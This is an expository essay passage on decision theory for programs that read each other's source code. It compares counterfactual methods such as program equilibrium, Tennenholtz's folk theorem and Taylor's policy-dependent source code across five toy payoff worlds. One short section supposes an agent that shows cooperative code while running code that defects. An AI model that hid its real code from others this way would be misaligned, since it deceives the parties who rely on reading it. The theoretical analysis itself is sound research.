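Separating the text, the function and the action also lets us model hardware faults. A cosmic ray can change which function a machine computes, but not what a given function returns. Suppose that in World 2 a fault makes the agent do the opposite of what its text returns one time in a hundred, while the reader's run is never affected. Setting the output to C then gives an expected payoff of 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 3 = 2.01, and setting it to D gives 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. Cooperating is still better, although the two moves no longer always match.

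### One text with two results

An obvious objection is that if the agent's text returns C, supposing that it returns D contradicts the text.

The reply relies on how one sets a variable in a causal graph. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* explains that we do this by a kind of surgery, deleting the equation that normally gives the variable its value. Here we delete the equation that derives the output from the text. Without it, nothing in the graph implies that the output is C, so we can set it to D without a contradiction.

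The surgery also prevents misleading inferences about why the agent chose as it did. Suppose an option is worth 6. An agent that assumes it chooses this option may conclude that the option is worth at least 7, because otherwise it wouldn't have chosen it. If we set the choice by surgery, we learn nothing about the reasons for it, and the option is still worth 6.

Call-only rewriting needs surgery too. It separates the action from the output, so the machine does something other than what it computed, whereas result-everywhere rewriting separates the output from the text, so the text returns something other than what it actually returns. Neither can happen in a deterministic world without faults. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point when defending their theory. They argue that a deterministic agent can take only one action, so causal decision theorists also have to imagine something impossible.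 The objection is therefore no reason to prefer call-only rewriting, though it has more force when made by someone who would change the text as well.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that one can't avoid the impossibility by asking what would happen if the agent used a different decision function. In Newcomb's Problem, the predictor has studied the agent's actual function. To keep the prediction accurate, one would have to imagine that the predictor treats the actual function as if it behaved like the new one, which brings back the original difficulty. This argument assumes that the predictor still studies the old function, so it doesn't apply if one also replaces the text that the predictor reads, as full rewriting does.

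This view needs an account of how anyone can reason about an impossible output. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) says that if the agent's function *f* returns *b* in situation *x*, then considering another action *c* means asking "What if *f*(*x*) = *c*?", even though *f*(*x*) = *b*. Topper regards this as a conceptual tool and hopes that one can derive implications from it anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians do something similar when they reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction.

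The comparison works well for an agent that is still deliberating, because it doesn't yet know which result is impossible. It works less well for someone who looks back on the decision and knows what the text returns. Topper argues that the two cases don't differ, because both involve the same question about *f*(*x*). But even if the question is the same, the person looking back already knows the answer, so ignorance can't explain why the question still makes sense.

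Suppose the agent's text in World 1 had been exactly `return 1`, so that it earned the 10. If we keep the text and change the result to 2, the world program awards 10 for the text and 1 for the result, for a total of 11. We would then have to say that the agent made a mistake by returning 1, even though no program can earn 11 and every program that returns 2 earns only 1.

Yudkowsky and Soares could respond that they don't regard such hypotheticals as possible worlds. They compare the hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper, which an agent uses to reach a decision and then throws away. The program `return 1` evaluates no hypotheticals, so the figure of 11 never causes it to make a mistake. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent. One might also dismiss World 1 as unfair because it rewards a particular text.

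This is a good defence of the method as a way of making decisions, but a weaker one of it as a way of judging decisions from outside, because an observer can ask about any program, including one that doesn't deliberate. An observer who thinks a different act would have required a different text does not get the figure of 11.

### Does a proof search compute the function?

World 5 raises a separate problem, because a reader that searches for a proof doesn't run the text but does more than compare characters. Before we can apply result-everywhere rewriting, we have to decide whether the search depends on the output of the agent's function or only on the text. The answer determines what the agent should do:

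| How the graph treats the search | Payoff if the output is C | Payoff if the output is D | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| It depends on the output | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |
| It depends only on the text, and it succeeds | 2 | 3 | Defect |
| It depends only on the text, and it fails | 0 | 1 | Defect |

An agent that defects in World 5 earns 1, and one that cooperates earns 2 if there is a short enough proof. Treating the search as only an inspection of the text therefore causes the same loss as call-only rewriting does in World 2.

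The usual descriptions of the theory do not settle how to draw the graph. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* mentions "instantiations and simulations", and it is unclear whether a proof search is either. *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) quotes a broader formulation, which also covers "other computations dependent on that logical computation". This would include the proof search if the search depends on the agent's output, but whether it does is the point at issue.

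Soares and Fallenstein raise the same difficulty for simpler opponents. They ask how to recognise that two programs implement the same algorithm if one is in a foreign programming language or has been deliberately made hard to read. Even finding every exact copy would not be enough, because in another of their examples the opponent does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs used here, the agent can expect 1.6 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, but only if the graph already contains an arrow from the agent's function to the opponent's move.

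There are good reasons for such an arrow in World 5. Yudkowsky and Soares require a predictor only to have an accurate representation of the agent's decision function, not to run the agent's code. They also give the example of a scribe in Paris who writes down whatever a calculator shows, so that what she writes depends on the calculator's output even though she calculates nothing herself. Someone who proves that a text returns C likewise reaches a conclusion about its output, often by going through the same steps as the computer. If the text is easy to analyse, the search succeeds when the text returns C and fails when it returns D, so the agent should cooperate.

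If the text is too convoluted for the proof search to succeed, the agent gets 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it should defect. A graph can represent both cases if the reader's move depends on the output and on whether a proof would fit into K characters. We change the output and keep the text, including its difficulty.

This works as long as we know how difficult the proof would be. But if the text in fact returns D and we want to know what would have happened if it had returned C, there is no proof that it returns C whose length we could measure. We could use the length of the shortest proof that it returns D as an estimate. This seems reasonable for a program that does a long calculation and then picks one of two letters, because most of the proof would deal with the calculation. Other programs might have one result that is easy to prove and another that would have been much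 harder, and we can't tell which kind of program we have from setting its output in a graph.

Yudkowsky and Soares's formula requires a graph that correctly shows what depends on the function's output, and they call finding these dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Causal decision theory also needs a graph, but Judea Pearl, who developed the method of setting variables by surgery, has explained how to work out causal relationships from observation and experiment. There is no comparable account for mathematical relationships. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), which restates functional decision theory as a choice between decision rules instead of actions, concludes that the theory would need something like a formal theory of logical causality.

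Yudkowsky and Soares defend their approach by noting that an agent doesn't need a complete theory of impossible suppositions. It only has to answer narrower questions, such as how a particular predictor's prediction would change if the agent's own function had a different output. People often manage this, because they notice when others are predicting them and take it into account. Someone who has written a short, simple agent and knows what the reader in World 5 is for could easily decide that the agent should cooperate. But they would be relying on their understanding of that reader, not on a rule that a program could apply to any reader.

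## View two: compare whole programs

Game theorists who study programs that read each other ask what a player would have earned by submitting a different program. This supposition is consistent because the text and the result change together, so they don't have to suppose that a text returns something it doesn't. They find the payoff by running the new program against the others.

In this counterfactual, the program's designer acts by choosing its source code before the game starts. The main dispute about this view is whether her comparison of programs is also useful to the program itself, which has to act with the code it already has.

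### Changing one program at a time

Tennenholtz based program equilibrium on the Nash equilibrium, the standard notion of a stable outcome, in which no player can gain by changing only her own choice. Here the choices are programs. Let `p_i` be player *i*'s program and `U_i` her expected payoff. The programs are in equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every program `q` that she could submit instead,

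```
U_i(q, the other programs) <= U_i(p_i, the other programs)
```

Suppose both players have submitted CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. One player considers her alternatives:

| Program submitted against CliqueBot | Her program's move | CliqueBot's move | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | C | C | 2 |
| `return "D"` | D | D | 1 |
| `return "C"` | C | D | 0 |

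Staying with CliqueBot earns the most, and no other program does better than `return "D"`.

CliqueBot's text is the same in all three rows, but its move changes because it receives a different text as input. The test can therefore support cooperation. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who considers switching holds the opponent's *action* fixed, so switching to defection always gains a point. Here she holds the opponent's *program* fixed, and its action can change when she submits a different program.

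Result-everywhere rewriting also gives 1 for defecting in this game, but for a different reason. Both CliqueBots compute the same function on the same input, so if that function had returned D, both would have defected. In the deviation test, the opponent defects because the source code it reads differs from its own.

A bad outcome can also pass the test. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any Nash equilibrium of the original game in which no player randomizes is also a program equilibrium when each action is replaced by a program that always plays it. So two players who both submit `return "D"` are in equilibrium, because each program ignores its input and defects whatever the other player submits. Duclaux and colleagues also consider games in which a program receives only some information about its opponent's text. If it receives none, submitting a program amounts to choosing an action,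 and the usual argument for defecting applies again.

The test also requires a payoff for every program a player might submit, including programs that contain errors or never finish. Tennenholtz uses a language without loops, so every program halts, and assigns a very low payoff to anyone who submits an invalid program. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* instead leaves the payoff undefined if the programs don't halt, and compares only programs that halt with probability 1 against the other players' programs. The question "What if I had submitted another program?" therefore has a definite answer only once someone specifies which programs are available.

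### What the threat of a different text can enforce

Tennenholtz's folk theorem states which payoffs a program equilibrium can produce, namely those that meet two conditions. It is named after similar theorems about repeated games, which game theorists knew long before anyone published them.

They have to be *feasible*, meaning that the players can obtain them on average if each player chooses an action, or a probability for each action, independently of the others. And they have to be *individually rational*, meaning that each player gets at least her threat point, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold her if she responds as well as she can:

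```
v_i = min over the others' strategies of (max over i's actions of U_i)
```

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat point is a payoff of 1. An opponent can hold a player to 1 by always defecting, but no lower, because she can guarantee herself at least 1 by defecting.

According to the theorem, the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that meet both conditions. Some of these payoffs are lopsided. Suppose player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates three times out of four. Player 1 then gets 1.5 on average and player 2 gets 2.25. Player 1 still does better by accepting this than by facing an opponent that always defects.

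The proof uses one program, which all the players submit. In Python it looks roughly like this:

```
def folk(me, texts):
    for i in range(len(texts)):
        if i != me and texts[i] != texts[me]:
            return draw(PUNISH[i][me])
    return draw(AGREED[me])
```

Here `me` is the number of the player whose program is running, and `texts` lists all the submitted texts. `AGREED` contains each player's part in the agreed outcome. `PUNISH[i]` contains the strategies the others use to hold player *i* to her threat point, and `draw` picks an action with the stored probabilities. If all the texts match, all the players play their agreed parts. If player *i* submits anything else, every other program finds the mismatch and punishes her. She then gets at most her threat point, so she gains nothing by switching.

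A three-player game from *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows why it helps to know whose text has changed. Players 2 and 3 can each give everyone 3, including themselves, or keep 8 for themselves. Player 1 can do nothing, or take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If players 2 and 3 both give and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6.

If player 2 keeps the 8 and nobody reacts, she gets 11. If player 1 takes 3 from her, she still gets 8, which is more than 6. She falls to 5 only if player 3 also stops giving. So the threat works only if both of the others punish the player who deviated. With Tennenholtz's program they can, because comparing the texts shows who that is. A program that simulates one randomly chosen opponent may find that player 2 keeps the 8 but be unable to determine whether she deviated first or was punishing player 3.

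*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that simulation-based programs can't produce every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of random numbers. Oesterheld notes that none of the more robust approaches, including proof-based ones, is enough to prove the theorem for games with any number of players. Comparing texts is crude, but it supports more agreements than any other available approach.

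Requiring players to randomise independently rules out some attractive deals. Suppose two friends want to meet at one of two cafés. They get 2 and 1 if they meet at the first, 1 and 2 if they meet at the second, and nothing if they miss each other. If they chose the café with a shared coin toss, they would get 1.5 each on average. If each tosses her own coin, they miss each other half the time, and no other pair of independent probabilities gives both of them 1.5. Tennenholtz adds that, in practice, a computer can store probabilities only to a finite precision.

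### Two programs that differ by a comment

Suppose one player adds the comment `# final version` to her CliqueBot and updates the program's stored copy of itself to match. Python ignores comments, but like Howard's extra spaces, this one is enough to make the two programs defect against each other, and each player gets 1. (Had she forgotten to update the stored copy, her program would still have recognised the other player's CliqueBot and cooperated with it. The other CliqueBot would have defected, leaving her with 0.)

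This pair fails the deviation test because either player could gain a point by submitting the other's exact text. If both do so at once, though, they swap texts and defect against each other again. The counterfactual correctly describes what each player could gain by switching alone, but it doesn't help them settle on a common text.

In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld illustrated this problem with one player who writes "if the two programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another who writes "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate". The players could avoid this mismatch by agreeing on a text beforehand, but that is difficult if they write their programs independently and perhaps years apart. Filan noted that the two versions also behave differently, since they cooperate with different opponents. There is therefore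 some reason to tell them apart even if only behaviour matters.

This fragility isn't a defect under the definition of program equilibrium. A pair of identical CliqueBots satisfies the definition, as does a pair of FairBots, which cooperate based on proofs and are unaffected by a stray comment in the code. Oesterheld told Filan that researchers in this field usually treat robustness as an intuitive notion and don't formalise it, and that a game theorist who saw his work at a conference found this strange.

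### Letting constant programs stand for actions

The deviation test compares programs, so to apply it to the original question about actions, we need a program to represent each action. The obvious candidates are constant programs. "What if the agent had defected?" then becomes "What if the agent had been `return "D"`?"

Barasz and colleagues call the program that always cooperates CooperateBot, to distinguish it from the action of cooperating. Against CliqueBot, a second CliqueBot cooperates and earns more than either CooperateBot or a program that always defects. Someone who compared only those last two programs would conclude that defecting was better.

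The LessWrong post *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* recommends almost this method. It treats the world as a function of the agent and, for each choice, constructs a new agent that makes that choice in the situation in question and otherwise acts as the old one did. If there is only one situation, the new agents are in effect constant programs. The method is meant to stop an agent from drawing false conclusions from proofs about its own behaviour. It seems to achieve this, because what a constant program does implies nothing about the old agent.

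The author concedes that an agent using this method would defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma with shared source code if its opponent cooperates only when that is what makes the agent cooperate. PrudentBot, which defects against programs that cooperate with everybody, is an example. Against PrudentBot, `return "C"` earns 0 and `return "D"` earns 1, so an agent using the method defects, although FairBot would have cooperated and earned 2. The author calls the proposal "blind to the difference between reliably making a choice and precommitting to it". A commenter called it basically causal decision theory, which seems right if the agent's choice happens when someone writes its program, since the new text then causes everything that readers do in response.

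The five test worlds show when constant programs give good advice. Suppose that the agent's text is longer than any constant program, and that no reader has stored the fingerprint of a constant program. The first two columns of payoffs give what the constant programs earn. The last two give what an agent with a longer text of its own earns if it follows the advice and if it does the opposite:

| | `return 1` or `return "C"` | `return 2` or `return "D"` | Advice | Agent follows it | Agent does the opposite |
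|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 10 | 1 | Return 1 | 0 | 1 |
| World 2 | 2 | 1 | Cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| World 3 | 0 | 1 | Defect | 1 | 2 |
| World 4 | 0 | 1 | Defect | 3 | 2 |
| World 5, text easy to analyse | 2 | 1 | Cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| World 5, text too hard to analyse | 2 | 1 | Cooperate | 0 | 1 |

For a designer who can still choose the program's text, the figures for the constant programs are all correct. If she submits `return 1` in World 1, she receives 10, which she could not have learned from call-only or result-everywhere rewriting. In World 5, she learns that the reader cooperates with a very simple cooperator.

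She should also consider programs other than the constant ones, though. In World 3 the reader has stored one fingerprint. If the text with that fingerprint returns C, submitting it earns 2, more than either constant program. In World 4, if a text on the list returns D, submitting it is the best option and earns 3. The game theorists' test covers these options because it compares all available programs.

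An agent whose text is already fixed can lose reward by comparing whole programs. In World 1 it returns 1 in the hope of a reward for a text it doesn't have, and gets 0 when it could have got 1. In World 3 it reasons that the reader would defect against either constant program, so it defects too. But the reader recognises the agent's actual text, runs it, and copies the defection. The agent gets 1, whereas an agent with a recognised text that returned C would have got 2.

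In World 5 the agent sees that `return "C"` would earn 2, so it cooperates. But if its own source code is too hard to analyse, it earns 0, because it chose as if its code were as easy to read as `return "C"`.

Comparing whole programs works in World 2 because the reader there responds only to the result. In World 4 it gives the right advice but the wrong figures, since the agent gets 3 for defecting, not 1. The advice is also right partly by luck. If the approved list had also contained `return "C"` but not `return "D"`, the constant programs would have earned 2 and 1, and the agent would have cooperated for 2 when it could have defected for 3.

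So a constant program can represent an action only if the programs that read it respond as they would to the agent's own text producing that action. One could try to improve the match with a replacement closer to the agent's text, such as a slightly edited copy.

### Should an agent reason like its designer?

One defence of this view is that the designer's standpoint is right even for an agent that already exists. The LessWrong post *Identity and quining in UDT* defends a position like this. UDT, or updateless decision theory, grew out of Wei Dai's proposal to treat the agent's surroundings as a program. The post calls the program or person that produces the agent its *precursor*, and holds that the correct decision algorithm is the one a rational precursor would build. In one version, the agent imagines that its precursor had produced a lookup table, a program with a hard-coded answer for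 every possible input. For an agent without inputs, this is a constant program.

The post argues for this with a variant of Newcomb's Problem in which the predictor simulates what a UDT agent would do in the player's place, whoever is playing. A UDT agent treats this as the usual problem, takes one box and gets $1,000,000. The closed box is therefore full for every player, so any other agent can take both boxes and get $1,001,000. A precursor who knows this would rather build an agent that takes both.

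But suppose the predictor simulates the correct theory, whatever that is, and the player follows it too. According to the post, the player should take both boxes and leave with $1,000. A commenter objected that the predictor is running the player's own theory, so the player controls the prediction and could have had the million by taking one box. The author replied that the precursor knows what the correct theory recommends and can't change it, so one box will be empty no matter which agent the precursor builds.

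The commenter varies what the theory recommends, and the prediction changes with it, whereas the author keeps the recommendation fixed and varies which agent the precursor builds. But the author's reply assumes that the correct theory recommends taking both boxes, which the commenter disputes.

Dai raised another worry in the discussion. An agent with more computing power than its precursor can simulate the precursor and find out which program it produced. The agent must then suppose something it knows to be false when it asks what would have happened if the precursor had produced a different program. The author suggested evaluating the options with only as much computing power as the precursor had. If the precursor is itself a deterministic program, the original problem returns, now about the precursor's output instead of the agent's.

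A more practical objection is that, even by the designer's own standard, an agent that decides by comparing constant programs is sometimes a bad agent to build. Suppose she has to submit a long program in World 1, perhaps because it must also handle many other tasks. She can't get the 10, so she wants her program to return 2, but this agent returns 1 and earns her nothing. In World 3, she wants her program to cooperate once the reader has its fingerprint on file, and this agent does the opposite. Comparing constant programs is useful to her while she is choosing what to submit, but that doesn't make it a good procedure for the submitted program to use.

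### If the other player's program had changed too

The deviation test keeps the other player's text fixed, and one can question this even for designers. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, points out that program equilibrium does not require the programs to match in worlds where a player chose differently. For example, two CliqueBots match in the actual world, but when one player considers submitting `return "D"`, she imagines a world in which her opponent still has CliqueBot, so the programs no longer match.

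Fourny's own solution, the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium, assumes that the players are rational and predict each other correctly in every possible world, including those that don't come about. A player can't then change her strategy while the other's stays fixed, because the other would have foreseen the change. Fourny finds the solution by repeatedly eliminating outcomes. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, which he discusses with the same payoffs as here, it takes two rounds:

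1. A player can guarantee herself 1 by defecting. This rules out both outcomes in which one player cooperates and the other defects, since the cooperator would get 0.
2. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain. A player who cooperates now knows that the other cooperates too, so she can guarantee herself 2. This rules out mutual defection.

Mutual cooperation is the only outcome left. Program equilibrium also allows mutual defection and the lopsided deals described above. Fourny's method never leaves more than one outcome but sometimes leaves none. He tried about 12 million games with three strategies per player, and about 9 million had a solution. He leaves open how to adapt program equilibrium to his stronger assumption.

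Whether the other text should change depends on how the two programs came about. If two strangers wrote them independently, either could have written something else without changing the other's program, so the deviation test describes each writer's options correctly. If one company installs the same program on both sides, replacing it changes both sides. `return "C"` then plays against itself and each side gets 2, while `return "D"` against itself gives each side 1. Fourny goes further and assumes that the players' choices depend on each other even if nobody copied anything. He argues that both players apply the same logic to the same facts, which is a strong assumption about two strangers.

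### Changing only the text

Text-only rewriting changes only what the readers see, so it shows which displayed text would benefit the agent. An agent that cooperates in World 5 with a text too hard to analyse gets 0, but it would get 2 if it displayed `return "C"` instead. The designer could get the 2 without deceiving anyone by simplifying her code to `return "C"`, because that program also cooperates.

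In other cases the method describes an agent whose displayed code differs from the code it runs. An agent that defects in World 2 while displaying `return "C"` would get 3, which no program can get if the reader receives the code that actually runs. Tennenholtz's setup rules out this mismatch because the players submit their programs to a computer that compares and runs the same files.

Text-only rewriting can't be used to choose an action, since it never varies the action, but it can help explain a difference in payoff. A player who replaces CliqueBot with `return "D"` against another CliqueBot loses one point. Changing the text alone loses her two points, because the opponent stops cooperating, and changing the action then regains one.

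## View three: a different act would mean a different text

On the third view, if a deterministic program had acted differently, its text would have been different too, because the text determines what the program does. We reason the same way about a working thermostat that turns the heating on when the room cools to 18 degrees. If it had turned the heating on at 21 degrees instead, we would conclude that someone had set it differently.

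Jessica Taylor, a decision theory researcher, proposed this view under the name "policy-dependent source code". Like the comparison of whole programs, it changes the program's text and result together. But here the new text follows from the agent's different act, whoever wrote the program, and not from a designer's decision to submit another one.

### The robot that reads its own code

In Taylor's example, a robot learns about physics and finds out that it is a robot with source code A. It believes it can do either X or Y, and it does X. Later it simulates A on everything it had observed before acting, and the simulation outputs X. But the robot remembers that it seemed free to do Y, and it wants to know what would have happened if it had.

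View one would keep code A and suppose that it outputs Y. Taylor objects that nobody has given a good account of such impossible worlds, and that anyone who reasons about one long enough runs into the contradiction. She thinks the robot has overlooked that its code would be different if it did Y. A program that does Y after reading that its code is A can't have code A, because A does X in that situation. It must have some other code, say B. But then it would have read that its code is B.

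Taylor's argument relies on the difference between a program's text and its *policy*, the rule that assigns an action to each possible series of observations. Many texts can implement the same policy, but no text can implement two. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot observes nothing except its own code, and that its policy only distinguishes between reading "A" and reading anything else. There are then four possible policies, and we can give each its own program:

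| Program | Policy on reading "A" | Policy on reading anything else | What it reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | X | "A" | X |
| B | Y | X | "B" | X |
| B2 | Y | Y | "B2" | Y |
| B3 | X | Y | "B3" | Y |

Program B's policy is to do Y when it reads "A", but it never reads "A", so it does X. What the robot would have done therefore depends on its policy for reading the *other* code. No program in the table does Y after reading "A" unless someone deceives it with the wrong text.

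### What happens to the contradiction

In the world that Taylor has the robot imagine, A still outputs X, but the robot isn't running A. This supposition doesn't contradict the rules of the programming language, so one can draw as many conclusions from it as one likes.

It also deals with the trouble that proofs can cause, as in the earlier example of an agent that recommended Medium because it could prove it would never return it. Suppose the robot reasons as follows before it acts:

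1. Code A outputs X.
2. My code is A.
3. So I will do X.
4. So if I do Y, the payoff is zero.

The last line is only vacuously true. If the robot accepts policy-dependent source code, it can't infer line 4 from line 3. Once it supposes that it does Y, it has to give up line 2. From line 1 it can then conclude only that its code isn't A, and it still has to work out what a program that does Y would earn.

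Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, asked how much of its knowledge the robot should set aside. If it keeps everything it has learned, including that its code is A, the contradiction returns. If it sets aside everything, including what it has worked out about programs, it can no longer reliably tell which texts go with which acts, since finding that out takes calculation.

Taylor answered that the robot should set aside its observations but keep its mathematical knowledge. It can use a proof that A outputs X while treating "my code is A" as dependent on its policy. This fits updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a whole policy as if it had observed nothing.

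### Reading on Monday, acting on Friday

Suppose the robot reads its code on Monday and acts on Friday. On Taylor's view, if it had acted differently on Friday, it would have read a different text on Monday. Taylor accepts this odd consequence, even though we normally assume that nothing the robot does on Friday makes any difference to what it read on Monday.

The robot's code existed before either day, and both the reading and the act depend on it, so this can be true without any signal travelling back in time. Still, standard models of decision problems assume that an agent's later actions make no difference to its earlier observations. Taylor admits that problems become harder to analyse without this assumption. She hopes to identify simpler kinds of environment where the assumption is safe, but thinks that relying on it when an agent learns its own code leads to incoherence.

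The dependence also goes back further than Monday. If the robot's code had been B, its programmers would have written B, so something about them would have been different too. Taylor traces this chain back to different random events, different initial conditions, different laws of physics, or a different place for the robot in the world.

Philosophers face a similar puzzle about human choices. In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Schwarz describes two intuitions about what would have happened if you had chosen differently in a deterministic world: no law of nature would have been violated, and the universe would have started out just as it did. The two seem incompatible, because the starting conditions and the laws together determine what you choose.

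For programs, the text corresponds to the starting conditions and the rules of the programming language to the laws. View one keeps the text and breaks the rules, whereas Taylor changes the text so that the rules still hold. According to Schwarz, philosophers widely expect that rejecting either intuition causes trouble for causal decision theory, though Gallow argues that one can keep both.

### Which other text?

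So far B has stood for whatever code the robot would have had, but calculating a payoff requires knowing which code that is. One participant in the discussion of Taylor's proposal objected that many programs do Y and that the proposal gives no way to choose among them. Taylor agreed. She said the choice doesn't matter in most decision problems, and in some others one can assume a family of programs, but the problem remains in theory.

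Which different text the agent would have doesn't matter in World 2, where the reader runs whatever text it receives and copies the result, so every program that returns D earns 1. It matters in Worlds 3 and 4, where the reader checks fingerprints.

A researcher who had worked on counterfactuals for programs suggested a simpler answer. If the robot had done Y, its code would have been A′, which is the same as A except that it does Y in this situation. The idea comes from Judea Pearl's method for evaluating counterfactuals, which uses two copies of the same model with the same background conditions. One copy represents what happened, and in the other we change one variable and see what follows.

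Taylor accepted this as the version of her view that changes the code as little as possible. But she had not seen an explanation of where A′ comes from in this version. If some process caused the robot to have the code A, something about that process must also have been different.

There is a further difficulty for agents without inputs, like those in the five test worlds. Such an agent only ever faces one situation, so all programs that return D behave alike, and "exactly like A except in this situation" can only mean that the *text* of A′ is as close as possible to that of A. This rules out replacing a long program with a constant program like `return "D"`, but it can leave several candidates. Consider this agent in World 5, where the reader cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that the agent returns C:

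```
def agent():
    x = long_calculation()
    if x > 0:
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

Suppose `x` turns out to be negative, so the agent returns D and earns 1. Suppose also that the calculation is too long for any proof about its result to fit within the reader's budget. What would the agent have earned if it had cooperated?

We could change one character, `>` to `<`, so that a negative number leads to C. But to prove that the new program returns C, the reader would have to prove that `x` is negative, and no such proof is short enough. The reader therefore defects, and the agent earns 0, which is less than it would have earned by defecting.

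We could instead insert the line `return "C"` at the top of the agent's code and leave the rest unchanged. The program then stops before it reaches the calculation, so the reader easily finds a proof and cooperates. The agent earns 2, so defecting was a mistake.

Both programs would earn what we calculated. We could count characters, which favours the first edit, but it is hard to see why the number of characters should settle whether the agent chose well. Another participant was untroubled by such choices and saw them as design freedom, because someone building a machine can choose whichever edits suit its purpose. That participant added that the choice might bother a philosopher looking for the one correct meaning of a counterfactual. It should also bother anyone who wants to know whether this agent made a mistake.

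### The small edit in World 3

Even a clear edit can lead to strange verdicts. In World 3, the reader copies the agent's action if it recognises the text's fingerprint, and otherwise defects. Suppose an observer who knows what the agent did asks afterwards what would have happened if the agent had done the opposite. She answers by changing only the letter that the agent returns.

Suppose first that the agent cooperated. Its text matched the stored fingerprint, the reader ran it and also cooperated, and the agent earned 2. The edited program returns D. Its fingerprint doesn't match, so the reader defects and the edited program earns 1. The observer concludes that the agent was right to cooperate.

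Now suppose the agent defected. Its text is again the one on file, so the reader ran it, copied the defection, and the agent earned 1. The edited program returns C, but its fingerprint doesn't match either, so the reader defects and the edited program earns 0. The observer concludes that the agent was right to defect.

So under the rule, whatever the agent did counts as right. Both verdicts rest on correct payoffs, but a recognised agent that cooperates earns twice as much as one that defects. The observer can't see this because any edit stops the agent from being recognised, and this loss counts against the act the agent didn't choose.

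An agent that used the rule to decide would have a related problem. It would have to know what it is going to do before it could tell which action leaves its text unchanged. If it expects to defect, it calculates 1 point for defecting and 0 for cooperating, so it defects. If it expects to cooperate, it calculates 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, but the agent gets one point less if it expects to defect.

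The table extends the calculation to the other worlds. It assumes that the agent is long, that the observer can change its returned letter or number without making the text easier or harder to analyse, and that no reader has the edited text's fingerprint. "First action" means returning 1 in World 1 and C elsewhere, and "second action" means returning 2 or D.

| | Agent took the first action: earned / edited program earns | Agent took the second action: earned / edited program earns | Verdict |
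|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | Return 2 |
| World 2 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 2 | Cooperate |
| World 3 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 | Whatever the agent did |
| World 4 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 0 | Whatever the agent did |
| World 5, text easy to analyse | 2 / 1 | 1 / 2 | Cooperate |
| World 5, text too hard to analyse | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | Defect |

The method does well in Worlds 1, 2 and 5. In World 5 it also avoids the problem view one had with a text that returns D, because there was no proof of cooperation to measure. The edited program returns C, so once we have chosen an edit, there is a definite answer to whether a short enough proof exists.

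It also gives a sensible answer about the agent in World 1 whose text is exactly `return 1`. This agent earns 10, and view one said it would have earned an impossible 11 by returning 2. The small edit produces `return 2`, which earns 1, so the agent was right to return 1. If the agent's text is instead `return 2`, the edit produces `return 1`, and the observer concludes that the agent missed a gain of 9. That is correct as a statement about programs, but according to the table, a longer agent that also returns 2 did nothing wrong. Two agents that did the same thing in the same world therefore get opposite verdicts.

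### Changing what came before the text

The bad verdict in World 3 comes from changing the agent's text while leaving the stored fingerprint as it was. Taylor's own version of the view suggests tracing the change back to the agent's author, who would have had to write something different. That might have affected the reader too.

Suppose the reader's author took the fingerprint from whatever program the agent's author had written. If the agent's author had written the edited program, the reader would have held that program's fingerprint, so it would have recognised the program, run it and copied its action. On this assumption, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the agent actually did, so the observer can criticise an agent that defected.

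In World 4, where the reader cooperates with every text on a list, the answer depends on how the list was compiled. If it includes every program submitted, the edited program would also be on it. Defecting then earns 3 and cooperating earns 2, so the agent should defect. If the list includes only programs that cooperated in an earlier trial, and the edited program would have defected in that trial, the edited program would not be on the list and would earn 1, so the agent should cooperate.

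These answers seem right, but the world program alone doesn't provide them. It contains the stored fingerprint or the list, but not the history behind them. Anyone tracing the change back in time needs that history and has to decide where to stop.

### Programs with odd exceptions

Demski argued that tracing a different act back to a different program can lead to very strange scenarios. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between going left, which has always yielded 10, and going right, which yields 5. After many rounds it has learned to go left. To consider going right, it has to imagine having a program that would go right despite this experience.

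Perhaps a program that goes right would come from a world where choices between 10 and 5 hardly ever come up, so nobody bothered to make the program handle them well. In such a world, going right might well yield 100. The agent compares this with the 10 it gets for going left, goes right, and receives 5.

Demski also described a series of programs that normally go left but contain a hard-coded exception. For a given number *N*, the exception makes the program go right once it has made at least *N* choices and has gone right at most one time in *N*. Suppose the worlds that produce such programs vary widely, and one in ten is far better than the real world. If the worlds are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of the first ten is this good.

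Say that it is the tenth. Whenever the agent has gone right no more than a tenth of the time, going right again would mean that it is the program with the tenth exception and lives in that much better world. This makes going right look attractive, so the agent does it until it has gone right more than a tenth of the time. It can then go left for a while, until that share falls back to a tenth and the exception applies again. Even with unlimited experience, it goes left only about 90% of the time and averages 9.5 per round instead of 10. Demski said that the argument was loose and that an agent of this kind might not reason this way.

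The small edit avoids this problem because it changes the program's text without changing the world around it. But then the edited text no longer fits the process that produced the program. Demski suspected that Taylor's proposal only moves the contradiction back a step, so that it lies between the program and its programmers instead of between the program and its result.

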